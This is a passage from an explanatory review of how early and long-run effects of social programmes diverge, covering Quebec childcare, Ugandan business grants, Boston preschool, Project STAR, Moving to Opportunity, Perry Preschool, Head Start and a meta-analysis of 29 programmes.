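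McCord traced the men about thirty years after the programme ended and published the results as *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects* (1978). About two-thirds of the treated men said it had been helpful, and some credited it with keeping them out of crime. But similar numbers of treated men and their matched partners had criminal records. Among those with records, 78% of the treated men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the untreated men. The treated men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness and to report stress-related disease. They tended to have less prestigious jobs, and those who had died had died younger.

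These results concern harm rather than convergence, which would have left the two groups alike. But McCord looked at many outcomes, so some differences would be expected by chance. The finding on repeat offending also compares only the men who had offended, rather than everyone assigned by coin toss. If treatment changed who became an offender, that comparison could mislead despite the random assignment.

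In a later analysis, *Cures That Harm* (2003), McCord found that the damage was concentrated among boys the study had sent to summer camp more than once. One explanation is that the boys won each other's approval at camp by boasting about misbehaviour. Each camper can still be compared with his matched partner, which makes the finding more convincing than a simple comparison of campers with other boys. However, the staff chose who went to camp, and may have chosen boys already heading for trouble.

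The finding about early deaths has not held up over a full lifetime. Brandon Welsh and colleagues followed the men into old age, by which time most had died, and found no significant difference in mortality between the groups (*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention*, 2019). This does not change the evidence on offending and illness in middle age. It is good evidence that five years of help did not produce the benefits participants remembered, and weaker evidence that the help made their lives worse.

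### Quebec's low-fee childcare

Quebec's childcare programme is sometimes cited alongside Tennessee's, but it was not a randomised trial. In 1997 the province began to offer childcare at five dollars a day, starting with four-year-olds, and by 2000 it had extended the offer to all children below school age. Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan studied it in *Universal Child Care, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being* (2008). They measured how outcomes changed in Quebec after the reform and subtracted the change over the same years in the rest of Canada:

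estimated effect = (Quebec after − Quebec before) − (rest of Canada after − rest of Canada before)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It removes fixed differences between Quebec and the other provinces, and any trend they shared. It gives the right answer only if, without the programme, Quebec's outcomes would have changed by the same amount as the rest of Canada's.

Quebec's childcare policy worked by the measures that governments usually watch first. Among two-parent families, childcare use rose by about 14 percentage points relative to the rest of the country, and mothers' employment rose by about 8 points. An evaluator who looked only at these figures would have recommended the programme. But Baker, Gruber and Milligan also had parents' reports, which already indicated that young children in Quebec had become more anxious and aggressive relative to those elsewhere,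 and that their motor skills, social skills and health had worsened. Parents also reported more hostile parenting and poorer relationships with their partners.

The children in Tennessee's programme had good early results, whereas in Quebec anyone who measured the children as well as their mothers' employment could have seen early signs of trouble.

*The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program* (2019) reported that the Quebec programme's negative effects on behaviour and emotional wellbeing had lasted into the school years. Young people who had been eligible later reported worse health and lower satisfaction with life, and police data showed higher rates of crime among them. The rises in aggression, hyperactivity and crime were concentrated among boys. There was no consistent effect on test scores. If these estimates are right, Quebec is another case of harm, which a study of school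 achievement alone would have missed.

The crime result is the most striking, but also the most exposed to the weakness of the design. The children reached their teens a decade or more after the reform, so other things had plenty of time to change in Quebec alone. For example, Canada introduced a new youth justice law in 2003. If the law affected how often police charged teenagers more or less in Quebec than elsewhere, the estimated effect of childcare could include that difference. The early findings on behaviour are less vulnerable to this problem because they came soon after the reform, though they rely on parents' reports.

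Other researchers dispute what the average means. Michael Kottelenberg and Steven Lehrer's *Targeted or Universal Coverage?* (2017) found that effects varied widely between families, and that some children, particularly from disadvantaged single-parent homes, benefited. The 2008 study had concentrated on two-parent families. Quality is also an issue, as it is in Tennessee, because Christa Japel, Richard Tremblay and Sylvana Côté's *Quality Counts!* (2005) rated most of the Quebec childcare settings it assessed as only minimally adequate. The Quebec results may therefore reflect a rapid expansion of mediocre care more than the effects of subsidised childcare in general.

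### Business grants in Uganda

The Ugandan case shows how a large effect can disappear without anyone ending up worse off. In 2008 the government invited groups of young adults in the country's poorer north to apply for grants to train in a trade and buy tools. The programme could not fund every suitable application, so Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez assigned the grants at random among 535 groups. Each successful group received a lump sum worth roughly $400 per member, about a year's income, and nobody supervised how the members spent it.

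*Generating Skilled Self-Employment in Developing Countries* (2014) reported that after four years the grants had raised earnings by 38% and business assets by 57%. People in the groups that received grants were also working longer hours and were more than twice as likely to practise a skilled trade. Four years is a long follow-up for a social programme, so an evaluator would have had good reason to conclude that a single payment could permanently raise young people's incomes.

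*The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (2020) found that after nine years the two groups had similar employment, earnings and consumption. The people with grants had stopped expanding their businesses, while those without had gradually raised their incomes through small businesses and casual work. The grant recipients still had more assets, though, and were more likely to work in a skilled trade.

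This is convergence, as in the preschool maths trials where the comparison children caught up. The nine-year earnings alone don't make the grants a failure, because the recipients had already had several years of higher income. But it would have been a mistake to assume at year four that the gain would continue. The early lead of California's work-first job programmes over training was a similarly poor guide to later earnings.

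The size of that mistake depends on how long the gain lasts. Suppose a grant adds $100 a year to someone's income, and an official discounts future money by 5% a year. If the official expects the gain to last forever, the grant looks worth $2,000. If the gain stops after eight years, the grant is worth about $650. That is still a good return on a grant of $400, but it is less than a third of what the official expected.

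## Which programmes showed little at first and benefits later?

Boston's preschools, a housing-voucher experiment in five American cities and many job-training courses looked disappointing at first and better some years later. In Tennessee, good kindergarten classrooms raised test scores straight away. That gain later disappeared, but the classrooms also raised pupils' earnings in adulthood.

A late benefit can mean that a programme did nothing at first, or that nobody measured what it did. Job training is the clearest case of the first, because researchers measured employment both early and late. In Boston, early gains may have gone unmeasured. Both explanations partly apply to the housing experiment.

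### Boston's preschool lottery

In the late 1990s, any four-year-old in Boston could apply to the city's public preschools, but there were more applicants than places. Parents ranked the programmes they wanted. The city gave priority to children who lived nearby or had a sibling at the school, and broke ties with random numbers. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023) treated the tie-breaking as a lottery in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*. For 4,215 of the 8,786 children who first applied between 1997 and 2003, the chance of a place depended on their random number.

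Some schools were harder to get into than others, so comparing all winners with all losers would have mixed the effect of an offer with differences in which schools parents chose. The researchers used the city's rules to work out each child's chance of an offer, then compared children with the same chance. An offer raised preschool attendance by 65 percentage points and on-time college entry by 5.4 points. As in the Tennessee lotteries, dividing the rise in college entry by the rise in attendance (5.4 / 0.65) gives the effect of attending, about 8.3 points.

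The table gives the main results. Each range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

| Outcome | Rate without an offer | Effect of attending (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started college on time | 46% | +8.3 | 2.4 to 14.2 |
| Ever started college | 65% | +5.4 | −0.3 to 11.1 |
| Ever graduated from college | 33% | +5.2 | −1.5 to 11.9 |
| Graduated from high school | 64% | +6.0 | 0.1 to 11.9 |
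| Took the SAT, a college entrance test | 69% | +8.5 | 1.8 to 15.2 |
| Juvenile incarceration during high school | 0.7% | −1.0 | −2.0 to 0.0 |

These ranges are wide, and the result for incarceration is especially uncertain because it depends on roughly 15 teenagers in the group without an offer. The estimated fall is larger than that group's incarceration rate, so chance has probably exaggerated it.

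Preschool probably got more of these children to college on time, but the college effect also shrinks, from 8.3 to 5.4 points, when late starters are counted, because some of the children who missed out on preschool went to college a little later than usual. The evidence that preschool helped more of them get degrees is weaker still, partly because the two youngest groups of applicants had not had time to finish a four-year course.

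An evaluator who waited until the end of eighth grade, nine years after preschool, would have seen almost none of this. Gray-Lobe and colleagues found no detectable effect on state test scores in any grade they examined from third to tenth. Nor did they find one on repeating a grade or on special education, where Tennessee's programme seemed to do harm. The two groups were level in middle school on a combined behaviour measure of suspensions, truancy, absences and incarceration (a difference of −0.01 SD), but in high school the children who had attended preschool did better by 0.17 SD.

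Boston's preschools could have left a gain in learning of ordinary size that the study was unable to detect. Across all grades, the estimated effects on test scores were close to zero in maths and 0.03 SD in English, but the study could not rule out gains of up to 0.12 SD in maths and 0.14 SD in English. In the meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues, the average effect left more than a year after a programme was between 0.07 and 0.14 SD.

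Missing records make the test score results less certain. The researchers found college records for about 99% of applicants, but state test scores for only about 85% of those without an offer. Children with an offer were 3.8 percentage points more likely to have a score, perhaps because public preschool made their families more likely to stay with public schools. Among the children in the state data, those with an offer were also more likely to qualify for subsidised lunches, a sign of low family income. That difference could have hidden a small gain in scores. The college results are therefore more reliable than the results on tests and behaviour.

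The study also has no scores from the preschool year, so it can't show whether the children gained anything at first. For children who attended later, Christina Weiland and Hirokazu Yoshikawa reported in 2013 that Boston's preschools improved academic skills and self-control during the preschool year. A 2019 follow-up of similar groups found no detectable effect on test scores by third grade. If the earlier children's scores followed the same pattern, Boston's preschools had an early effect on test scores that faded and a later effect on college entry. This is uncertain because the city expanded and reorganised its preschools after 2005. The earlier children had attended a more uneven programme, in which school principals chose the curriculum.

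Many children who lost the lottery went to preschool elsewhere. From changes in enrolment at other preschools as Boston's programme shrank and grew, Gray-Lobe and colleagues estimate that 33% of its extra pupils would otherwise have gone to Head Start, 29% to private preschools and 38% to no preschool. These estimates assume that nothing else drove the changes in enrolment. If they are roughly right, Boston's comparison children were more likely to have attended preschool than Tennessee's, most of whom stayed at home.

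Boys seem to have benefited more than girls. Attending preschool raised boys' high-school graduation rate by 16 points, while the estimate for girls was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The difference between boys and girls across all the main outcomes was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

The applicants are now roughly 27 to 33 years old, so researchers could soon tell whether the extra schooling raised their earnings. Gray-Lobe and colleagues hope to study this.

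### Tennessee's kindergarten classrooms

Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee in the late 1980s, tested whether small classes help young children. It was unrelated to the state's later preschool programme. The experiment randomly assigned 11,571 children and their teachers to classrooms within their schools at some point between kindergarten and third grade. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, used tax records to study how the children fared as adults.

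Small classes raised test scores and college attendance. Their effect on earnings at age 27 was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of a few per cent. Some summaries nevertheless report this result as no effect.

The better-known result concerns "classroom quality". The phrase suggests that observers sat in the classrooms and rated the teaching, but Chetty and colleagues measured quality by how well a child's classmates did on tests at the end of the year. In simplified form:

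classroom quality for a child = classmates' average score − average score of other children in the same grade at the school

Suppose a child's classmates score at the 56th percentile on average, and the other children in the grade score at the 50th. The classroom's quality is then 6 points. The calculation leaves out the child's own score, because otherwise a bright child in the classroom would raise its measured quality.

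Because children were randomly assigned to classrooms, those in different classrooms at the same school should have been alike on average when they arrived. If one classroom finished well ahead, its children had probably benefited from something there, perhaps a better teacher, a smaller class or classmates who were easier to learn alongside. Some classrooms would also have received abler children by chance. The measure doesn't separate these causes, so a school can't use it to decide what to copy.

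Children in higher-quality classrooms scored higher on tests at the end of the year. Their lead faded in later grades, yet they were more likely to attend college and earned more at 27. Being in a classroom one standard deviation higher in quality raised earnings by about 3%. A separate analysis that did not use test scores also found that adult earnings differed between classrooms in the same school by more than chance would explain. Gains on non-academic measures, such as teachers' ratings of effort, lasted after the test-score gains faded.

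An evaluator would have seen STAR's early benefit at the end of kindergarten but no longer by eighth grade, so waiting longer would have led to a worse judgement unless the wait lasted into adulthood. Gray-Lobe and colleagues suggest that immediate test-score gains may be a better guide to long-run effects than scores a few years later.

This evidence isn't enough to support that as a general rule. Chetty and colleagues defined a good classroom partly by its early test scores, so their main measure could only identify classrooms with early gains. The early gains from Tennessee's preschool programme had reversed by sixth grade, though its effects in adulthood are still unknown.

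### Housing vouchers in five cities

The Moving to Opportunity experiment went through two large evaluations before anyone found that it had raised earnings. Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 families with children who lived in subsidised housing in very poor neighbourhoods of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery placed each family in one of three groups:

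- The restricted-voucher group received help with private rent, but for the first year could use it only in neighbourhoods where fewer than 10% of people were poor. They also received advice on finding a home.
- The ordinary-voucher group could use their vouchers anywhere.
- The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

The vouchers quickly changed where families lived. Among families with children under 13, 48% of those offered a restricted voucher used it. A year later, the children who had moved with one lived in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate 36 percentage points lower than where they would otherwise have lived.

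The programme did not raise earnings at first. *Moving to Opportunity Interim Impacts Evaluation* (Orr, Feins and colleagues, 2003) reported on the families four to seven years after they joined. Adults who received the restricted voucher felt safer and had better mental health, but they did no better in the job market. The children's test scores had not improved. Girls were generally doing better than girls in the control group, while boys were more likely to take risks.

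HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* (2011) measured results 10 to 15 years after families joined the programme. Adults in the voucher groups had less diabetes, extreme obesity and depression, but there was still no detectable effect on their work or earnings. In *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (2013), Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues found no detectable effect on young people's schooling either. At that point, it was reasonable to think that better neighbourhoods improved people's health and safety but not their incomes.

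Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then linked the families to federal tax records up to 2012 and grouped the children by their age at the lottery. Children under 13 whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group, which averaged $11,270. Dividing by the 48% who used the voucher gives a gain of about $3,500, or 31%, for those who moved. They were also more likely to go to college.

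Children who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery earned $967 less a year if their families were offered the restricted voucher. That loss is not statistically significant, but it differs significantly from the gain among younger children (p = 0.02).

### Why the earlier reports missed the gain

Chetty and colleagues repeated their analysis with the data and age groups that earlier researchers had used. The table shows the estimated effect of being offered the restricted voucher on yearly earnings. An estimate generally has to be about twice its standard error before researchers can distinguish it from zero.

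| Age at the lottery | Age when earning | Tax years | Effect of the offer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 24 or over | 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| All children | 24 or over | 2008–2012 | +$302 | $578 |
| Under 13 | 24 or over | 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| All children | 24 or over | 2008 only | −$237 | $757 |
| Under 13 | 16 to 21 | Up to 2012 | −$31 | $230 |
| All children | 16 to 21 | 2008 only | −$286 | $411 |

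The earlier evaluations had grouped younger and older children together. Even with data up to 2012, this grouping alone would have hidden the younger children's gain, because losses among the older children offset much of it.

Most of the younger children were also too young in 2008, when the final evaluation's earnings data ended. A child who was eight at a lottery in 1996 was then 20. Only the oldest of those who were under 13 at the lottery had reached 24, which gave the researchers 552 people to compare. The estimated gain in that group, $1,841, is slightly larger than the later figure. The benefit may well have existed in 2008, but the group was too small for anyone to tell it apart from chance.

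Chetty and colleagues had plenty of data on the younger children's earnings between 16 and 21, however, and still found an effect close to zero. Many people that age are studying or in casual work, so their earnings are a poor guide to their careers. Most of the children therefore had no earnings gain yet at the final evaluation, and more data from that year would not have revealed one.

Early results could also have misled an evaluator about younger boys whose families had moved with restricted vouchers, because the programme's effects on them appeared to change direction twice. In the first few years, these boys had fewer behaviour problems than boys in the control group. As teenagers they did moderately worse in education and took more risks. In their mid-twenties they earned more, though the result for boys alone falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.085).

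The fall in neighbourhood poverty was a better early sign of later earnings, but only for younger children. For them, the ordinary voucher reduced neighbourhood poverty by about half as much as the restricted one, and its estimated effect on earnings was also about half as large. Teenagers and parents moved to similar neighbourhoods but had no gain in earnings. An official forecasting earnings from neighbourhood poverty would have needed to know that age mattered.

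### How solid is the housing result?

Researchers had already looked for effects among the Moving to Opportunity families by dividing them by sex, race and city. With enough subgroups, some will show a "significant" result by chance, and the age pattern could have been one of them. Chetty and colleagues respond that they had predicted it before they looked, based on separate research on families who moved across the country. They also tested both age groups together and rejected the hypothesis that the restricted voucher had no effect on earnings in either (p = 0.02). Adjusting for differences in family background lowered the estimated gain from $1,624 to $1,299, which was still statistically significant.

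The estimated gain also fell fairly smoothly with age at the lottery, by $364 for each extra year, and reached zero at about 13. This fits the idea that children benefit from each year in a better neighbourhood but are harmed by the upheaval of moving. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because children who moved when younger also spent more years in their new neighbourhoods, and the pattern may instead reflect teenagers finding moving harder.

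Chetty and Hendren (2016), in *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility I*, also found that the neighbourhoods where children grow up affect their later earnings. They studied more than seven million American families who moved. Because these families chose when and where to move, the study relies on comparing children who moved at different ages.

Eric Chyn's *Moved to Opportunity* (2018) compared children whose families had to move when Chicago demolished some of its public housing blocks in the 1990s with children in nearby blocks that remained standing. As adults, the displaced children were 9% more likely to work and earned 16% more. Brian Jacob had earlier found that Chicago's demolitions had no effect on children's test scores, so here too an evaluation using test scores would have missed the benefit.

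How long the gains last is less certain. Chetty and colleagues project that a child who moved young with a restricted voucher would earn about $302,000 more over a lifetime, but they had to extrapolate from earnings in the mid-twenties. Uganda's business grants raised earnings for several years, but the comparison group then caught up.

### Job training

David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined 207 studies of programmes for unemployed people in *What Works?* (2018). The programmes included training, help finding a job, subsidies for private employers and temporary public jobs. On average, they raised the share of participants in work by 1.6 percentage points in the first year after the programme ended, 5.4 points in the second year and 8.7 points after that.

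Training accounts for part of this growth. Its effect rose from about 2 points in the first year to between 6 and 7 points in later years. The effect of help with finding a job stayed at only 1 or 2 points.

The benefits of job training are slow to appear, partly because people on a course have less time to look for work while the comparison group keeps applying for jobs. Economists call this the lock-in effect. When the course ends, trainees may have to catch up with the comparison group before their new skills show in the employment figures.

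The averages for each period come from different sets of studies, and programmes with long follow-ups may be unusually good ones. But when Card, Kluve and Weber compared early and late results for the same programmes, the effect of training still tended to grow, mainly between the first year and the second. Also, only about a fifth of the estimates come from randomised trials. Most of the others compare participants with similar people who did not take part, and the two groups may have differed in motivation or in other ways the researchers could not see. This is less worrying because the randomised and non-randomised studies gave broadly similar results.

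The first-year and third-year results both measure employment, so the small early effect does not come from switching measures, as it could when early test scores are compared with later college attendance. A skills test at the end of the course might have shown a benefit sooner, but someone who needed a wage would have seen little benefit in the first year.

A government that compared programmes by employment after six months would see little difference between training and help finding a job. It would probably cut the training because that usually costs more, even though training had the larger effect on employment from the second year on.

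## Are sleeper effects real?

Perry Preschool, a small programme in Michigan in the 1960s, is probably the best-known example of a sleeper effect in education. Its effect on IQ had disappeared by about third grade, yet the people who had attended did better in several ways as adults, though researchers still disagree about how much better. Across 29 programmes with adult follow-ups, the benefits in adulthood are small on average, about the size of the early effects that remained a year or two after the programmes ended.

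### Perry Preschool

The study enrolled 123 Black children from poor families in Ypsilanti, a town near Detroit. They joined at about age three, and the entry rules required an IQ between 70 and 85. Children in the programme group went to preschool for two and a half hours each weekday during the school year, and a teacher visited them at home every week. Most took part for two years. Researchers collected data every year until the children were 15, and again at 19, 27 and 40. At 40, they interviewed more than 91% of the original group.

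*Analyzing social experiments as implemented* (Heckman, Moon and colleagues, 2010) reports that the programme children's IQ scores rose sharply at first, but that by about age eight the effect had vanished for boys and was small for girls. The table shows some later results, before any statistical adjustment.

| Outcome | Women: comparison | Women: programme | Men: comparison | Men: programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
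| Graduated from high school | 23% | 84% | 51% | 48% |
| In work at 19 | 15% | 44% | 41% | 55% |
| In work at 27 | 55% | 80% | 56% | 60% |
| In work at 40 | 82% | 84% | 50% | 70% |
| Average number of arrests by 40 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 8.2 |

The women's benefits were visible while they were still at school. By age 19, schools had classed 36% of the comparison girls as mentally impaired, against 8% of the programme girls. An evaluator could have found this difference in school records without waiting for adulthood, but would have missed it by looking only at IQ.

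The men's results look much more like a sleeper effect. Preschool had little effect on their schooling, and at 19 they were no more likely than the comparison men to have worked in the past year. At 27 they earned about $880 more a month, and their advantage in employment was clearest at 40.

### Do Perry's results hold up?

The study included only 51 women and 72 men, so a few unusual participants could change the averages. It also measured more than 715 outcomes. If the programme had done nothing, about 36 of those would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

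The assignment was not properly random either. Staff ranked the children by IQ, put alternate children into two groups, and swapped some to balance sex and family background. They then tossed a coin to decide which group would get the programme. Afterwards they moved five children of working mothers out of the programme group, because those families would have struggled with the home visits and the half-day timetable. Children of working mothers had higher test scores at the start, so moving them probably made the programme look slightly worse than it was.

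Heckman and colleagues tried to deal with all three problems. They shuffled the labels "programme" and "comparison" among children from similar backgrounds 30,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. They adjusted for the children's starting IQ, whether the mother worked and whether the father lived at home. Then they sorted the outcomes into categories, such as crime or employment at 40, and raised the p-values to allow for the number of outcomes in each category.

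The evidence for an effect on women's high-school graduation remained very strong (p below 0.001). The effects on men's employment at 40 (p = 0.024) and number of adult arrests by 40 (p = 0.041) also remained statistically significant. In related work, Heckman and colleagues estimated a return of 6% to 10% a year on the money spent.

The economist Michael Anderson had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention* (2008). For Perry and two other early programmes, he combined many outcomes into a single index for each of three stages of life, which left far fewer tests to correct for. He found substantial benefits for girls but no statistically significant long-term benefits for boys. He also thought the much-quoted effect on men's crime was probably overstated, partly because the other programmes showed little sign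 of it.

Heckman and colleagues say they disagree with Anderson because he treated the assignment as a simple lottery and used indices that mix crime, employment and education. For the crime result, their own figures suggest that the indices matter more. The p-value for men's adult arrests was 0.039 before any adjustment and 0.041 after all of them, so adjusting for the swapped children made little difference. The adjustments mattered more for employment at age 40, lowering the p-value from 0.059 to 0.011 before the correction for multiple outcomes.

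Anderson's index is better for testing whether the programme helped men overall, and separate families of outcomes are better for testing whether it reduced crime. Heckman and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which assume that the programme could not have done harm. Tennessee's results make that hard to take for granted. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.05 for men's employment and 0.08 for their arrests.

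The evidence from Perry is strongest for the women, who showed early benefits. The men's late gains most resemble a sleeper effect, but they are the most disputed result, and the local economy may also partly explain them. When the men started work in the 1970s, Michigan's car industry offered good jobs to men without a high-school diploma, so extra schooling would have gained them little. The industry declined as they reached their late twenties, and the men who had been in the programme were somewhat more likely to move away. Heckman and colleagues accept that this makes the results a weaker guide to what would happen elsewhere.

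### Head Start's disputed late benefits

Head Start is a much larger programme than Perry, but the evidence for its late benefits is no more settled. David Deming (2009) used a national survey to compare siblings when one had attended Head Start and another had not. This controls for whatever the siblings shared, such as their parents' education. Test-score gains faded during the school years. But *Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start* (Pages, Duncan and Bailey, 2018) reports that, in Deming's study, the siblings who had attended were more likely to finish high school and spend at least a year in college, and scored higher on an index of several outcomes in young adulthood.

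In a fuller version of that work, Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019) repeated Deming's analysis with another decade of data. They found no statistically significant effect of Head Start on the earnings of the people he had studied, and mixed evidence on other adult outcomes. When they applied his method to children born later to mothers in the same survey, the estimated effects were mostly negative. With all the children combined, the effects on school-age and early adult outcomes were generally close to zero.

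One plausible reason for the difference is the mothers' age. The survey follows the children of a fixed group of women, so children born later had older mothers. Older mothers often have more education and income, so Head Start may have added less to what their children got at home.

The alternatives to Head Start may also have improved. A sibling who missed Head Start in later years was probably more likely to attend another preschool, which would shrink the measured effect. The National Head Start Association's *2017 June Compendium Part 1* cites two 2016 reanalyses of a Head Start trial, one by Feller and colleagues and one by Kline and Walters. Both found much larger effects after allowing for comparison children who had gone to other programmes. The association represents Head Start providers, so it has an interest in the larger figures.

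The sibling method can also be biased, because parents have reasons for sending one child and not another. If a family used Head Start when money was short, the child who attended also lived through the family's poorer years, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. If parents sent the child they thought would benefit most, it would look more effective. The mix of reasons could have changed between the older and younger children, and some of the difference would then have nothing to do with Head Start. Chance could also explain part of it.

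A randomised trial avoids the sibling problem, but the published results from Head Start's trial mostly concern early childhood. In *Does Head Start Do Any Lasting Good?*, Gibbs, Ludwig and Miller report that the programme raised academic outcomes by 0.15 to 0.3 SD by the end of the programme year, but that the effects were no longer significant by the end of kindergarten or first grade. They thought it premature to call the programme ineffective, because researchers understand so little about how preschool improves adult lives. That is fair, but this lack of understanding is no particular reason to expect a late benefit.

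Some of the trial's early effects did carry over. *Re-Examining the Head Start Impact Study* (2026), a conference paper, used data on more than 4,000 children and treated local providers as separate small trials. Providers with larger effects on cognitive skills at posttest tended to have larger effects a year later (a slope of 0.44) and two years later (0.31). The slopes for social and emotional skills were lower, at 0.25 and 0.19. Effects lasted longer in some places than in others, and what the comparison children were doing instead did not seem to explain why. These findings are preliminary.

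### What happens across 29 programmes

People can support almost any claim about late effects by citing one famous study, so Hart and colleagues collected every American randomised trial or lottery they could find of programmes that ended before high school. Each study had to measure both children's skills at the end of the programme and their lives after age 18 or the end of high school. From more than 7,000 records, they found 25 studies covering 29 programmes, with 179 effects measured at the end of the programmes and 497 in adulthood.

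The programmes included home visits by nurses, charter schools and courses to prevent drug use. They lasted about two years on average, and the adult measurements came about 14 years after posttest. Where they could, Hart and colleagues included results that the original researchers had not highlighted, calculating some from tables of averages or correlations.

They averaged the effects in several ways. The table gives the results in SD.

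| Method | Posttest | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the outcomes within each programme first | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Treat every outcome separately | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Use only the 13 programmes that repeated a measure | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

If sleeper effects were common, these figures would dip in the middle and rise sharply in adulthood. Hart and colleagues found no widespread pattern of that kind. Early effects shrank, and adult effects were about as large as what remained of the early ones. The size of the adult effect is less certain because it almost triples when every outcome counts separately.

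The first row also indicates roughly how much programmes differ. Hart and colleagues estimate that a programme's true average effect on adult outcomes would usually lie between 0.00 and 0.09 SD, so a big revival across the whole of adult life is unlikely.

A small average effect across adult outcomes could still hide a revival in one of them. If a programme raised earnings by 0.20 SD and changed nothing else, and researchers measured 16 adult outcomes (about the average number for these programmes), the average effect would be just over 0.01 SD. A government might still care a great deal about the rise in earnings.

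Several well-known candidates for sleeper effects are also missing from the 29. Boston's preschool study has no scores from the end of preschool, Deming's sibling comparison was not a randomised trial, and the collection covers STAR's small classes rather than its high-scoring classrooms. The meta-analysis is good evidence that sharp revivals are not the usual pattern, but it can't rule out that some individual cases are real.

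### The units problem

Some sleeper effects may come partly from a change of units. Researchers usually report effects on test scores in SD and effects on adult lives in everyday units such as percentage points. In an invented example from Hart and colleagues, a programme's effect on test scores falls from 0.20 SD to a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD. Years later, the programme raises college enrolment by a statistically significant 3 percentage points, so the effect seems to have disappeared and returned.

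In the data that Hart and colleagues collected, however, a 3-percentage-point increase in college enrolment is only about 0.05 SD. Few trials could tell an effect of 0.05 SD from one of 0.02 SD. The programme may have had the same small effect throughout, which researchers reported as no effect on test scores but as three more students in every hundred enrolling in college.

Boston's results can be read this way. Using the same conversion, the 8.3-point rise in on-time college entry is about 0.14 SD, and the low end of its range, 2.4 points, is about 0.04 SD. The study's results are also consistent with lasting test-score gains of 0.12 SD. A steady effect of 0.08 SD on both test scores and college entry would fit these results without any effect fading and re-emerging.

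Late benefits still matter. Most parents would probably rather see a small rise in their child's chance of going to college than in the child's third-grade reading score.

A small lasting gain in test scores doesn't fully explain an equally large gain in college entry. Test scores are only loosely related to how people fare later, so a gain in scores should lead to a smaller gain in college entry. If the correlation were 0.4 and the programme affected college entry only through scores, a lasting gain of 0.05 SD in scores would raise college entry by only 0.02 SD. When the two effects are the same size, something besides the measured scores probably contributed to the gain in college entry.

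### Do bigger early effects lead to bigger adult effects?

Hart and colleagues plotted each programme's average adult effect against its average posttest effect and fitted a straight line:

adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × posttest effect

The line predicts an adult effect of about 0.04 SD for a programme with a posttest effect of 0.10 SD, and about 0.07 SD for one with a posttest effect of 0.30 SD. An official who chose the second programme over the first would therefore gain less than 0.03 SD in adulthood, despite its lead of 0.20 SD at posttest. Most of the average adult effect comes from the line's intercept, 0.03 SD.

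Even this weak relationship may not exist, because the slope is not statistically significant. The table shows how much the slope changes with the choice of early measurement, adult outcome and programmes.

| Early measurement | Adult outcome | Programmes | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posttest | All | 29 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Posttest, leaving out Perry | All | 28 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Posttest, leaving out Higher Achievement | All | 28 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
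| Posttest | High-school completion | 12 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 6 to 12 months | All | 18 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1 to 2 years | All | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 2 years, same measures as at posttest | All | 8 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

Perry had the largest average effect of the 29 both at posttest and in adulthood. It is so far from the other points that it can tilt the whole line, and removing it takes away most of the slope. The slope becomes steeper if Higher Achievement, an after-school and summer programme for able middle-school pupils, is removed instead. With Perry included, the data are compatible with a true slope from slightly below zero to about 0.4.

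The slope of 0.94, the most striking result, implies that programmes with larger effects one to two years after they ended also had larger effects in adulthood, almost one for one. If that were right, evaluators could learn much more by waiting a year or two than by measuring at posttest. It would also count against Gray-Lobe and colleagues' suggestion that immediate test-score gains may be the better guide.

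But 13 programmes are too few to support that conclusion. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a range of about 0.2 to 1.7 for the true slope, and one unusual programme could affect this estimate even more than Perry affects the one based on 29 programmes. Hart and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they estimated so many slopes that one or two would probably have looked significant by chance. When they kept only outcomes that researchers had also measured in the same way at posttest, the slope for one to two years stayed high but was no longer significant, and the slope for six to twelve months fell to about zero.

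The result for high-school completion is easier to interpret, because all 12 programmes measured much the same thing. Finishing high school also comes sooner after childhood than most adult outcomes, so a stronger link with posttest effects would make sense. Yet when Hart and colleagues grouped all the educational outcomes together, posttest effects predicted that group less well than other adult outcomes. Neither result deserves much weight until researchers have more programmes to compare.

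Early cognitive gains predicted adult effects slightly better than social and emotional gains did (slopes of 0.16 and −0.06), but the difference was not statistically significant. On the "soft skills" account, social and emotional gains should have been the better predictor.

For now, the posttest results in these trials are a poor basis for ranking programmes by their likely adult effects. Early effects may still matter, since a useful relationship could easily have gone undetected with so few programmes.

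### Selective follow-up and reporting

Hart and colleagues found little sign that researchers follow participants into adulthood mainly when the early results are good. The average posttest effect was 0.15 SD in the trials with adult follow-ups, compared with 0.20 SD in their larger collection of educational trials. The programmes with adult data may still have been unusual in other ways, such as their funding.

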